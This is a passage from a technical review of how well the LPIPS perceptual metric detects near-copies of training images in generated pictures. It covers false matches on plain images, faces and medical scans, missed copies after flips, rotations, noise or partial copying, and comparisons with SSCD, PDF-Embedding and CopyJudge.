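Pixel distance has the same weakness, as its false matches between blue skies showed. Using a relative distance, which is small only if an output is much closer to its nearest neighbour than to the next few, doesn't fix it. *SolidMark* (2025), which proposes a way to measure memorisation, reports that nearly single-coloured CIFAR-10 images were still the strongest matches under a relative pixel distance. The same may not be true of LPIPS, but the result is a reason to test a relative LPIPS distance on plain images before relying on it.

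A better remedy is to stop the background from diluting the difference. One way is to use the 16-tile distance from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which counts only the tile that differs most. In the example, each tile covers 6.25% of the frame. If the product lies entirely within one tile, it fills 80% of that tile, which scores about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If it straddles four tiles equally, each scores about 0.12, still four times the original score. However, one altered corner can cause a copy to be missed, so it makes sense to use the tile distance to sort images that the ordinary distance has already flagged.

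### Faces from the same clinic

Unrelated pictures can also be close because every picture in the collection shows the same thing in the same way. *FaceKit* (2026), which presents software for measuring the faces of people with rare diseases, tested this with LPIPS on patient photographs. The researchers trained a generator on 3,602 photographs of people with 50 conditions and held out 957 photographs of other patients, which they used to set the thresholds. They then generated 4,785 synthetic faces and measured the distance from each one to the nearest training photograph of the same condition. They repeated the test with ArcFace, a face-recognition network that measures whether two pictures show the same person.

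| Held-out photographs below the threshold | Synthetic faces below it, LPIPS | Synthetic faces below it, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.17% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 0.65% |
| 5% | 8.6% | 2.78% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 6.09% |
| 20% | 26.4% | 12.73% |

At the 5% threshold, LPIPS flags synthetic faces 1.7 times as often as real ones. In the art audit, it flagged generated pictures less often than human-made works. Using real images as controls can therefore underestimate or overestimate the false-flag rate for generated images.

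The excess probably doesn't come from copying. A copied photograph would show the same face, but ArcFace found fewer matches among synthetic faces than among real ones at every threshold. Copies would also gather at the smallest distances, but LPIPS shows no excess at the strictest threshold. The researchers think the generator reproduced the way the photographs were taken, such as their lighting and texture, and that these similarities lowered the LPIPS distances. The ArcFace check might miss a badly degraded copy, since Dombrowski and colleagues report that recognition networks lose accuracy on degraded images.

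*FaceKit* also compared pairs of real photographs. The distribution of LPIPS distances between two photographs of the same patient overlapped by 0.836 with the distribution for two different patients, where 1 would mean identical distributions. For ArcFace, the overlap was 0.062. A low LPIPS distance between two portraits is therefore very weak evidence that they show the same person. This is not a failure of copy detection, because two photographs of one person taken on different days are not near-copies.

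### Medical scans

Scans can be even more uniform than faces. In *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) prepared brain MRI scans in the usual way, removing the skull, aligning the brain to a standard template, evening out the brightness and keeping one slice through the middle. After that, any two scans show an oval of the same size in the same place on an empty background. The exact pattern of folds, which takes up little of the frame, distinguishes one patient from another.

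Three experts labelled 13,170 pairs of real and generated slices as duplicate, similar or different. The team then tested several detectors, including one that uses SSCD with cut-offs designed for everyday images. That detector found every duplicate, but it classified only 28% of the different pairs as different, and 71% of the pairs it flagged as duplicates were not duplicates. On chest X-rays, it classified only 5% of the different pairs as different, and 89% of the pairs it flagged as duplicates were not duplicates.

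The team did not test LPIPS, so these figures are not its error rates. The same cause would affect LPIPS, though, because its backbone was trained on everyday photographs and its weights on judgements of damaged photographs. An empty background lowers the distance further. A follow-up study, *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026), trained a network on brain scans to give similarity scores on the same scale as SSIM, where 1 means identical. The cut-offs that worked best treated pairs as unrelated up to a score of 0.76, so two brains with no particular resemblance can score that high.

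The size of the reference set also matters. *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer’s Disease* applied an existing copy measure (again not LPIPS) to 880 generated scans, and it flagged 91.25% of them. That comparison used 4,080 training images but only 880 test images. With 880 of each, the rate fell to 63.5%. Even then, the measure flagged 38.5% of real test scans, which the generator did not produce. A separate check based on image vectors found no near-copies among the generated scans.

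An LPIPS value is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Balancing Fidelity, Utility, and Privacy in Synthetic Cardiac MRI Generation*, Edirisooriya, Kawya and colleagues (2026) report that heart scans made by three generators were on average 0.36 to 0.41 from their nearest training scans, and conclude that the models did not copy. They do not report the matching distance between real scans of different patients. A distance of 0.36 would be suspiciously small if real scans were typically 0.5 from their nearest neighbours, but reassuringly large if they were typically 0.3 apart.

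*DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmed GANs 2026* (2026), an entry in a contest on generating private CT images, includes an LPIPS baseline. The team first shortlisted similar training slices using networks trained on medical images. They flagged a generated slice if its smallest LPIPS distance fell below a low percentile of the distances between training slices and their nearest neighbours in the training set. This adapts the threshold to how alike the scans are. The threshold could be too low if the training set contains neighbouring slices from one patient's scan, which may be only millimetres apart and nearly identical. Measuring each training slice only against other patients' slices avoids this.

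## When does LPIPS miss copies?

A copy can be far from its source in LPIPS distance if the model has mirrored, cropped, rotated or shifted it, or if one of the two images is noisy. LPIPS can also miss an object that a model has copied exactly into an otherwise new scene.

### Why position matters

LPIPS compares the channel values at each position in one image's feature map with those at the same position in the other's. If a generated image mirrors its source, LPIPS compares activations from the source's left edge with activations from its right edge, and only a strip down the middle still lines up.

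Other changes move the image content less. The table shows how far a point 100 pixels to the right of the centre moves in a 256 × 256 pixel image.

| Change to the picture | Distance the point moves |
|---|---|
| Shift by 3 pixels | 3 pixels |
| Rotation by 2° | 3.5 pixels |
| Crop to the middle 80% of each side, then enlarge | 25 pixels |
| Rotation by 30° | 52 pixels |
| Horizontal flip | 200 pixels |

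Deeper layers are less sensitive to shifts in the image because their receptive fields are larger. In AlexNet's first layer, each activation depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, and after a 4-pixel shift the old and new patches share 7 of their 11 columns. In the fifth layer, they share 159 of 163. After a 16-pixel shift, the first-layer patches no longer overlap, while the fifth-layer patches still share 90% of their width.

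Larger receptive fields help much less with flips and rotations. A flip can move an object 200 pixels, which is more than the width of AlexNet's largest receptive field. Flipping also changes which filters respond. A filter for edges that go from light to dark doesn't respond to the same edge in reverse, so even the middle strip of a mirrored picture, which barely moves, produces different channel values. Rotation has a similar effect because it tilts every edge.

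Even a one-pixel shift can change the activations. AlexNet's first layer applies its filters at every fourth pixel, so a fine stripe may line up with a filter in one image and fall off-centre in the other. Sampling a pattern too coarsely causes errors called aliasing, which Ghildyal and Liu (2022) identify in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* as one reason LPIPS reacts to shifts that people can't see.

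### One altered copy

In the paper on their copy detector, ADMCD, Chen and colleagues measured the LPIPS distance between one generated copy and its reference image, then altered only the copy and measured the distance again.

| Change to the generated image | LPIPS distance from the reference |
|---|---|
| None | 0.233 |
| Covering 10% of it | 0.315 |
| 20% crop | 0.335 |
| Blur | 0.335 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.373 |
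| Poisson noise (like the noise of a camera in dim light) | 0.375 |
| Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel) | 0.444 |
| Vertical flip | 0.519 |
| Speckle noise (stronger in bright areas) | 0.569 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) | 0.612 |
| 30° rotation | 0.615 |

The vertical flip raised the distance about twice as much as the horizontal one. This may be because many pictures are lighter at the top and darker at the bottom, so the sky still lines up with the sky after a horizontal flip.

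In Chen and colleagues' retrieval example, described earlier, the five candidates for another generated image scored between 0.342 and 0.503, but only one was the right match. A threshold high enough to flag the mirrored copy at 0.373 would also flag three of those candidates, and a threshold high enough to flag the rotated copy would flag all five. The scores come from different images, so this comparison is only a rough illustration.

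Each test is a single example, and the team was comparing its own method with LPIPS. In another example from the same paper, speckle noise gave an LPIPS distance of 0.416 and a 30° rotation gave 0.563, so the size of the effect depends on the picture.

ADMCD also does worse in these tests than the paper suggests. It flags a pair as a copy if its similarity score is above 0.938. In the first example, only three of the ten altered images (the blurred, cropped and rotated ones) stay above that threshold, and the mirrored copy scores 0.886. In the second example, seven of the ten stay above it. The paper says the second copy passes every time because its scores never fall below 0.85, but that is inconsistent with the paper's threshold of 0.938.

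People usually recognise a picture after it has been rotated, flipped or cropped. In *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, Çağlar and Temizel (2026) asked 88 people whether pairs of satellite images showed the same scene. Participants answered correctly 97% of the time with unaltered images, 94% after rotations of up to 45°, 92% after flips and 90% after crops that kept at least half the picture. Added noise reduced accuracy to 79%. Satellite images have no natural right way up, so people might find upside-down faces or rooms harder to recognise.

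### Larger tests of small shifts and rotations

*HAPS* (Gubanov, Illarionova and colleagues, 2026) tested similarity measures on 256×256-pixel microscope images of breast tissue. Each image was shifted or rotated by increasing amounts and compared with the original. The table, calculated from the paper's sensitivity figures for LPIPS with VGG, gives each median distance as a share of the distance at the largest shift or rotation.

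| Shift | Share of largest distance | Rotation | Share of largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 pixels | 30% | 2° | 53% |
| 2.6 pixels | 52% | 4° | 72% |
| 5.1 pixels | 83% | 8° | 90% |
| 10.2 pixels | 100% | 12° | 100% |

As an image is rotated, LPIPS rises steeply at first and then levels off, so a 2° tilt adds more than half as much distance as a 12° tilt. Tissue images are probably a hard case because they contain many small, densely packed cells. For portraits, *Real-Time Radiance Fields for Single-Image Portrait View Synthesis* (2023) reports that a small misalignment changed LPIPS very little, while SSIM and a score based on mean squared error changed a lot.

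*Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver et al., 2024) compared LPIPS with human vision on 250 images from each of four collections. The study used people's ratings of damaged images to find the LPIPS distance at which a change becomes visible, then measured how much rotation, shifting or enlargement produces that distance. People began to notice a rotation at about 3.6°, but on ImageNet photographs LPIPS reached that distance at 0.15°. For enlargement, the thresholds were 3% for people and 0.9% for LPIPS.

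The estimates are rough, and the LPIPS rotation figure has an error of ±0.11°. On tiny pictures of handwritten digits, LPIPS reached the visible level at a rotation of 3.7°, almost the same angle as for people. A near-copy threshold would normally allow larger distances than this test does, since a copy can differ visibly from its source.

Small shifts matter less when LPIPS is used only to rank two damaged versions of the same picture. Ghildyal and Liu shifted both altered patches in each of the 36,344 BAPPS test examples and counted how often the closer patch became the further one. With AlexNet and images 256 pixels square, a one-pixel shift reversed 2.8% of the rankings and a three-pixel shift reversed 3.8%. At 64 pixels square, where the same shift is a larger share of the picture, these rose to 6.8% and 9.7%. Rankings by pixel distance reversed more often at that size, 12.3% and 28.8%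 of the time.

Detecting copies is harder than judging which of two images is closer to a reference, because a single threshold has to work for many different pictures. Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues (2020), in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, shifted the reference patches in both BAPPS tests by up to five pixels. At five pixels, LPIPS's agreement with people's forced choices fell by only 0.5 points, because both distances in each choice rose together. Its score on the same-or-different test fell by 7.1 points, from 61.5 to 54.4. That test ranks distances from many different pictures together, as a copy threshold does, so the larger fall is the better guide to copy detection.

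### Noise in flat areas

Because LPIPS scales every list of activations to length 1, a little noise can dominate the list in a plain area, where the activations are weak. Suppose the same noise adds 0.05 to the second of two channels in a clear sky and in a brick wall:

| | Clear sky | Brick wall |
|---|---|---|
| Activations without noise | (0.02, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Activations with noise | (0.02, 0.05) | (5, 0.05) |
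| Contribution to the distance, with weights of 1 | 1.26 | 0.0001 |

The noise is equally strong in both places, but the sky contributes more than 10,000 times as much to the distance. The effect is usually smaller in real skies, because filters that detect patches of colour can respond strongly to an even blue. The learned weights also reduce some differences and remove others.

This matters for generated images even if nobody adds noise on purpose, because a model may reproduce a grainy photograph without the grain, or with grain in different places. Either way, the activations in plain areas of the output and the source are likely to differ.

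Bhardwaj and colleagues added artificial fog to photographs and worked out how much Gaussian noise would produce the same distance. Matching the fog took less noise with LPIPS than with two other measures, so LPIPS reacts less to haze relative to noise. People, however, can see even the lightest fog at a glance. The team suggests that the classifier inside LPIPS has learned to ignore overall changes in lighting, but doesn't treat the test as conclusive. LPIPS is therefore probably more likely to miss a grainy copy than a faded one.

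Halving the width and height of both images before comparing them halves the typical size of noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, but also removes fine detail that could distinguish a copy from a similar picture.

### When only part of the picture is a copy

LPIPS averages over the whole frame, so it can miss a copied object in new surroundings. If the average distance outside the copied part is 0.6, the earlier formula, $(1-f)b$, gives 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 for an image in which a copied figure fills a quarter of the frame. A copied logo that fills 5% gives 0.57, close to the 0.60 of a picture with nothing copied. The score would fall below 0.2 only if the copied part filled more than two-thirds of the frame.

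Those numbers apply only if the object stays in the same place. If the model moves it to the other side of the picture, almost nothing lines up and the distance returns to about 0.6.

Other whole-image scores can also miss partial copies. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) shows that SSCD can miss a copied region that has hardly changed, because new surroundings can sharply lower the similarity score. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) adds that reusing part of a training image can be enough to violate privacy or copyright.

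Somepalli and colleagues made artificial partial copies to test detectors, because no labelled collection matched their definition of copying. They did not test LPIPS, so the LPIPS values in the last column of the table are estimates from the formula, assuming an average distance of 0.6 wherever the pictures don't match. The middle column gives SSCD's mean average precision, which is highest when the true sources come first in the search results.

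| Artificial copy | SSCD score out of 100 | Estimated LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half of an image, cut along a diagonal, with the rest generated | 99.9 | 0.30 |
| A square filling a fifth of an image, with the rest generated | 96.1 | 0.48 |
| A square patch pasted at a random place in another image | 89.8 | about 0.6 |
| An object or background, altered and pasted into another image | 66 to 67 | up to about 0.6 |

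The alterations in the last row included flips, blurring, colour changes, and moving and resizing the objects. SSCD performed poorly on those images even though it was trained to find copies. LPIPS probably rates an image with a moved patch as no more similar to the original than an unrelated picture.

### Comparing regions

One remedy is to compare the images region by region and keep the smallest distance. For example, a program could cut both images into 16 tiles and compare each matching pair. A copied figure that fills four whole tiles would then score close to 0.

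Using the smallest tile distance creates more false flags. Two plain white corners would match perfectly, so the program would have to ignore blank tiles. More comparisons also make an accidental match more likely. If each pair of unrelated tiles independently has a 1% chance of falling below the threshold, 16 pairs have a 15% chance of at least one false match. Comparing every tile in one image with every tile in the other, to catch objects that have moved, makes 256 pairs and raises the chance to 92%. The threshold therefore has to be set using control images that go through the same tile comparison.

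The distance map offers another way to score one region. If $D(p)$ is the distance at pixel $p$, and $M(p)$ is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside it, the regional score is

$$d_M=\frac{\sum_p M(p)\,D(p)}{\sum_p M(p)}$$

*Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) uses LPIPS to judge a program that matches points between two photographs, scoring only the area visible in both. For copy detection, the scored region should follow the outline of an object in one of the pictures. If a checker instead picks the area with the lowest distances on the distance map, even unrelated pictures can get a low score.

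The surroundings also affect the map inside the object. AlexNet's fifth-layer receptive fields are 163 pixels wide. If a square object 256 pixels wide fills a quarter of a 512-pixel image, only about an eighth of the fifth-layer positions over the object have receptive fields entirely inside it. The rest depend partly on the new background.

Cropping both images to the figure before running LPIPS removes the background from the calculation, but the matching crop in the source is hard to find. Trying a 256-pixel crop every 16 pixels in each direction across a 512-pixel image takes 17 × 17 = 289 comparisons. Three crop sizes and mirrored versions bring the total to roughly 1,700 per source image, which is practical for a few candidates but slow for a large reference set.

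Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, use the image generator itself to find the region to compare. Their method is aimed at partial copying, such as a trademarked logo in a new scene, and it works as follows:

1. While the model generates an image, record its cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the image is linked to each word of the prompt.
2. Combine the maps into a mask that highlights the areas with the strongest links.
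3. Use CLIP to turn each patch of the generated image into a vector, and combine these vectors, giving more weight to patches under the mask.
4. Compare the combined vector with the vector for every patch of the reference image, and give the closest patches most of the influence on the score.

The last step uses the formula

$$S=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_j \exp\bigl(\beta\cos(g,u_j)\bigr)$$

where $g$ is the combined vector, $u_j$ is the vector for reference patch $j$, and a higher $\beta$ gives the closest patch more influence. Suppose that the reference has 256 patches, one with a similarity of 0.9 and the others with 0.2. With $\beta=20$, the score is about 0.90, while a simple average would be 0.20. Because the method compares the region with every reference patch, the copied object doesn't have to be in the same place.

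AMCR agreed with the labels more often than LPIPS did on both datasets in the paper. But it needs a suspected source and access to the generator's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for a private model. It also combines the whole highlighted area into one vector, so a small copied logo may still be missed if the mask covers several objects. CLIP responds strongly to subject matter, so two different drawings of an apple could also score highly.

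### Aligning the images first

If the whole picture is a copy, a program can align the two images before it runs LPIPS. For example, it can match distinctive points, such as corners, between them. If one combination of shift, rotation and scaling accounts for most of the matches, the program applies it to one image and compares the area that both images cover.

This works best on detailed pictures, since plain ones may have too few distinctive points to match. In Chen and colleagues' first example, a score based on matching such points was 0.276 both before and after the 30° rotation, but fell to 0.155 after blurring. Resampling a rotated image also blurs it slightly, which adds some LPIPS distance.

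A simpler approach is to try several alignments and keep the smallest distance:

$$d_{\min}(x,x_0)=\min_{T}\,d\bigl(T(x),x_0\bigr)$$

Here $T$ runs over a list of changes, such as flips and crops. A flip is easy to undo because flipping the image again restores every pixel. In Chen and colleagues' first example, a second flip would bring the mirrored copy's distance back from 0.373 to 0.233.

The list should include the most likely changes. Somepalli and colleagues trained their own generators on randomly flipped and cropped pictures, a common way to get more variety from a training set. A model trained this way can easily produce a mirrored or cropped copy. Rotated copies are probably rarer unless the training pictures were also randomly rotated.

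For a photograph 768 pixels wide and 512 high, checking a square crop and its mirror image every eight pixels takes 66 comparisons, and the best crop can still be up to four pixels out of place. Checking the four positions on each side of that crop takes eight more comparisons, though the first round may have picked the wrong crop to refine. Testing every whole-degree rotation from −10° to 10° in the first round multiplies its comparisons by 21, to 1,386 per source image.

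LPIPS can also miss a copy whose colours have changed, though comparing the images in greyscale may help. Gubanov and colleagues compared neighbouring slices of tissue that laboratories had dyed in different colours, using a pathologist's ratings as the standard. LPIPS with SqueezeNet and no learned weights had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.407 for colour images and 0.485 for greyscale ones. This improvement may not carry over to ordinary pictures, and greyscale makes it harder to distinguish products that differ only in colour.

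### Variants that tolerate more change

Ghildyal and Liu changed AlexNet to reduce aliasing. In their shift-tolerant LPIPS, the first layer applies its filters at every pixel instead of every fourth pixel, blurs the result slightly and then keeps every fourth position. The later layers use similar blurring wherever they shrink the feature map.

On images 256 pixels square, this version reversed 0.6% of rankings after a one-pixel shift and 1.5% after a three-pixel shift. Ordinary LPIPS, retrained in the same way, reversed 2.9% and 3.7%. Agreement with people's choices on BAPPS was nearly the same, at 70.5% compared with 70.7%. The main drawback is extra computation, since the first layer applies its filters at 16 times as many positions. Its scores also need a new threshold. The tests covered shifts of up to three pixels, so they are not evidence that it catches mirrored or heavily cropped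 copies.

PIM, a measure from Bhardwaj and colleagues, is also robust to small shifts. They trained it on consecutive video frames, in which objects often move slightly. Shifting the reference patch by two pixels lowered its same-or-different score on BAPPS by about one point, compared with 3.3 points for LPIPS.

*Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2022) found that comparing activations position by position failed on every pair in its test of shifted images. Averaging each channel over the image, or sorting its activations by size before comparing them, worked better. However, both methods ignore position, so they discard the layout that helps to identify a near-copy.

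People can also deliberately alter an image to raise or lower its LPIPS score. E-LPIPS and R-LPIPS are variants designed to resist this.

*E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) averages the LPIPS distance over many random changes to the images, including small shifts, flips, changes in brightness and reductions in size. It applies the same change to both images, so it doesn't correct for a flip or shift in only one of them. On Ghildyal and Liu's test with images 256 pixels square, a one-pixel shift reversed 5.8% of E-LPIPS rankings, twice the figure for ordinary LPIPS. Some of those reversals may come from the method's randomness.

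E-LPIPS agreed with 69.2% of people's choices on BAPPS, so averaging reduced accuracy only slightly. But each comparison under a random change takes about 10% longer than an ordinary LPIPS comparison with VGG, and Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 of them for a precise distance. That takes about 330 times as long as one ordinary comparison.

*R-LPIPS* (2023) keeps AlexNet's filters and retrains only the channel weights, using deliberately altered images. It resisted such changes better than LPIPS in the paper's tests, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it always will. It still compares activations at matching positions, so it probably has the same trouble as LPIPS with mirrored copies.

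## How does LPIPS compare with other detectors on labelled copies?

LPIPS did poorly in the main test compared with detectors built to find copies. On 4,000 image pairs that people had rated for copying, its best threshold flagged all but two of the pairs. The poor result is partly due to the test, because many of the pairs counted as copies probably weren't near-copies.

### How the other detectors work

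In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) introduced SSCD to help photo-sharing sites recognise reposted images. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same 2D source image, so a second photograph of the same scene doesn't qualify.

During training, a program makes two altered versions of each photograph in a batch and adjusts a network so that the two versions get similar vectors and versions of different photographs get dissimilar ones. The alterations include flips, crops, blur, rotation, colour changes, JPEG compression and added text or emoji. Occasionally the program pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another to imitate a partial copy.

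A second part of the training penalty pushes apart the vectors of different photographs:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{match}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\min_{j}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{match}}$ rewards similar vectors for matching versions, $z_i$ is the vector of image $i$, and the minimum runs over images made from other photographs. Spreading the vectors out makes a given similarity mean roughly the same thing for different kinds of picture, so one threshold can work for all of them. LPIPS's fitting did nothing to spread its vectors out in this way. Raising $\lambda$ improved the network's copy detection but worsened its object recognition.

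SSCD users can also correct an image's score for generic content by subtracting its average similarity to its closest matches in a background collection. If that average is 0.6 for a clear sky and 0.2 for a distinctive portrait, and each scores 0.7 against some source image, the corrected scores are 0.1 and 0.5. However, this correction makes copies of ordinary-looking images harder to detect.

SSCD still makes mistakes on generic pictures. *MONET* (2026), which describes a dataset for training image generators, used SSCD to remove 5.22 million images that an older duplicate finder had missed, but it also shows false matches between images built on the same template, with similarities of 0.92 and 0.91. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that some generated images had high SSCD scores only because their texture was plain.

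DreamSim responds to layout, pose and subject. But Fu and colleagues fitted it to judgements of which of two images is more similar to a reference, with no copies labelled, so it has no built-in copy threshold either. The two main tests below did not include it.

PDF-Embedding predicts how much one image replicates another, on a scale from 0 to 5. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*, trained a network to give each image six vectors, one per level. To compare two images, the program computes the cosine similarity between their vectors at each level and predicts the level with the highest similarity. "PDF" stands for probability density function. For a pair that people rated 3, the training target puts the most probability on level 3 and some on levels 2 and 4, because a prediction that is off by one level is a smaller error than one that is off by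 several.

The last detector is a vision-language model that looks at both images and answers in words. It can explain its answer and follow instructions about what to ignore, which a distance metric like LPIPS can't do. But it is slow. *CopyJudge*, which uses several copies of GPT-4o, takes 88.7 seconds per pair. Comparing one output with a million reference images, one pair at a time, would take 2.8 years, so this method is only practical for a short list of candidates.

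### The D-Rep ratings

PDF-Embedding was trained on D-Rep, a dataset that Wang and colleagues built for the purpose. They compared 1.8 million prompts from real users with the titles of 12 million web images and kept the 40,000 closest matches. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate an image from each matched prompt and paired it with the real image whose title matched.

Ten trained labellers each rated 4,000 pairs. Each left about 600 undecided, and the group settled those by vote. The work took a month.

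| Level | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| 5 (total replication) | 6.94% |
| 4 | 17.61% |
| 3 | 25.54% |
| 2 | 18.09% |
| 1 | 15.90% |
| 0 (no replication) | 15.92% |

The pairs come from matching text, so the real image may not have influenced the generated one. A real poster and a generated picture of the same superhero could get a high rating even if the model was never trained on that poster.

The test results suggest that the ratings reflect subject matter more than copying in SSCD's sense. Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's scores and the ratings, where 100% is perfect. SSCD reached 29.1%, below CLIP (36.8%) and ResNet-50 (37.5%), an ordinary object classifier. GPT-4V, an older vision-language model, had the highest correlation of the publicly available models, at 47.3%, and PDF-Embedding reached 56.3%.

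In four example pairs that people rated 5, the SSCD similarities were 0.04, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.10. One pair that people rated 0 scored 0.23. Wang and colleagues conclude that SSCD can't handle the way generators alter images, because it was trained on flips, crops and similar edits. That may be part of the reason, but one would also expect a similarity of 0.04 for two different pictures of the same subject, which SSCD is supposed to tell apart.

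### The CopyJudge experiment

*CopyJudge* compared LPIPS with four other automatic measures and its own vision-language judge. The first test used the 4,000 D-Rep pairs that Wang and colleagues set aside for testing. Pairs rated 4 or 5 counted as infringing and the rest as non-infringing.

The second test used 10 cartoon and comic characters, such as Mickey Mouse and Batman, and 10 famous artworks. Three image generators made pictures of each. The researchers picked one infringing and one non-infringing picture per generator for each character and artwork, which gave 60 of each kind.

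The table gives accuracy and F1, both in per cent. RLCP, explained below, combines LPIPS with CLIP.

| Method | Accuracy, D-Rep | Accuracy, characters | Accuracy, artworks | F1, D-Rep | F1, characters | F1, artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 27.42 | 51.67 | 50.00 | 42.32 | 67.42 | 66.67 |
| LPIPS | 26.85 | 56.67 | 66.67 | 42.29 | 68.29 | 67.74 |
| SSCD | 43.65 | 58.33 | 90.00 | 44.37 | 70.59 | 90.32 |
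| RLCP | 27.02 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 42.23 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| PDF-Embedding | 79.90 | 61.67 | 81.67 | 57.10 | 71.60 | 80.70 |
| CopyJudge | 75.67 | 91.67 | 93.33 | 51.04 | 90.91 | 92.86 |

Each method's accuracy and F1 determine how many infringing pairs it flagged and how many non-infringing pairs it passed. For LPIPS on D-Rep, the only whole numbers that fit are 1,072 infringing pairs flagged and 2 non-infringing pairs passed. The next table assumes that those 1,072 are all the infringing pairs in the test, which would leave 2,928 non-infringing pairs. Each cell gives the number of infringing pairs flagged, then the number of non-infringing pairs passed.

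| Method | D-Rep (of 1,072 and 2,928) | Characters (of 30 and 30) | Artworks (of 30 and 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 1,065 and 32 | 30 and 1 | 30 and 0 |
| LPIPS | 1,072 and 2 | 28 and 6 | 21 and 19 |
| SSCD | 899 and 847 | 30 and 5 | 28 and 26 |
| RLCP | 1,067 and 14 | 30 and 0 | 30 and 0 |
| PDF-Embedding | 535 and 2,661 | 29 and 8 | 23 and 26 |
| CopyJudge | about 507 and 2,520 | 25 and 30 | 26 and 30 |

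Flagging every D-Rep pair as a copy would give an accuracy of 26.80% and an F1 of 42.27%, practically the same as LPIPS. RLCP's F1 is slightly below 42.27%, so the search for its best threshold probably didn't include flagging every pair.

The paper also plots each method's scores for the infringing and non-infringing samples, and describes the boundary between the two groups as relatively more distinct for CopyJudge. The counts support this for characters and artworks, where CopyJudge flagged none of the 60 non-infringing pictures. But on D-Rep it missed about half of the infringing pairs, and about 45% of its flags were wrong.

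### What the threshold search did to the figures

For each method, the researchers tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1. They don't mention using separate images for this search, so they seem to have tuned every method on the test images, which would make each score a best case.

Choosing the best threshold can't inflate the results much with 4,000 pairs, but it can with 60. If a method scored the 60 character pictures at random, its best threshold would separate the two groups at least as well as LPIPS did about 59% of the time. Random scores would match or beat SSCD's result 44% of the time and PDF-Embedding's 20% of the time, so none of the three shows convincing skill on characters. On artworks, random scores would match or beat LPIPS only about 4% of the time, so LPIPS probably does detect something there.

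Choosing the threshold by F1 also explains why LPIPS flagged nearly everything. F1 can be written as

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{copies flagged}}{\text{pairs flagged}+\text{copies in the set}}$$

Flagging one more pair that has a chance $q$ of being a copy adds $2q$ on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. That raises F1 whenever $q$ is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 42%, flagging any pair with more than a 21% chance of being a copy raises the score on average.

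About 27% of the test pairs are labelled as copies. LPIPS could have improved its score by leaving the pairs with the largest distances unflagged, but only if fewer than 21% of those pairs were copies. Apart from two pairs, the search found no such group, so even pairs with large LPIPS distances were often labelled as copies. This is much stronger evidence against LPIPS than its 26.85% accuracy, because with a strict threshold it could have matched the 73.2% accuracy of a program that flagged nothing. CopyJudge's 75.67% accuracy is a small improvement on that 73.2%.

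### Testing on copies of the same image

LPIPS's result on D-Rep is weak evidence of how well it detects near-copies, since so few D-Rep pairs seem to be near-copies. Dombrowski and colleagues instead made known copies by altering images from five collections (celebrity portraits, two sets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and CT slices) with blur, noise, rotation, JPEG compression, or changes in brightness or contrast.

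The paper that introduces the detector LCMem compares it with 26 existing methods. LCMem compresses an image with the same kind of encoder that image generators use, then turns the result into a vector of 512 numbers. In training, one network first learns to recognise the person or patient in an image. A second network then learns to give an altered image the same vector that the first network gave the clean version.

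The 26 methods don't include LPIPS. The closest one compares features from VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of one of LPIPS's backbones, without LPIPS's learned weights. The table shows results for the strongest alterations, which included a 30° rotation and JPEG compression at quality 10. The AUC is the chance that a copy scores higher than an unrelated pair. The last column gives the share of copies that score above a threshold that flags 5% of new images when the program searches the whole training set.

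| Method | AUC | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| LCMem | 0.993 | 69.6% |
| SSCD | 0.996 | 48.7% |
| pHash (a short code for an image's coarse pattern) | 0.945 | 56.9% |
| SSIM | 0.942 | 40.8% |
| Mean squared error | 0.948 | 33.5% |
| Untrained network | 0.824 | 16.8% |
| VGG-19 features | 0.892 | 3.3% |

SSCD has the highest AUC but finds fewer than half of the copies, because the two columns use different non-copies. The AUC compares each copy with random pairs, which are easy to tell apart. The threshold in the last column has to exclude the closest of up to 122,825 training images, and some X-rays of different patients look very similar. SSCD finds 97.3% of the copied portraits, compared with 88.7% for LCMem, but only 28.4% of the copies in one X-ray collection.

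The VGG-19 result is a reason for caution about LPIPS, although it doesn't measure LPIPS itself. Features from a network trained to recognise everyday objects seem to distinguish X-rays poorly, and even an untrained network found more copies. LPIPS compares features position by position, which might help it detect blurred copies but would make it worse at detecting rotated ones.

Yin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *FaceKit* tested LPIPS on narrower questions, as described earlier. None of them reports how many copies LPIPS finds at a fixed false-flag rate in a large reference set, which is the figure an auditor needs.

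### PDF-Embedding as an auditor

Wang and colleagues used PDF-Embedding to check the outputs of six image generators against the 12 million images in their collection. Counting outputs at predicted levels 4 and 5 as replications, they report rates from 10.91% (Stable Diffusion XL) to 20.21% (Midjourney), far higher than in most other audits.
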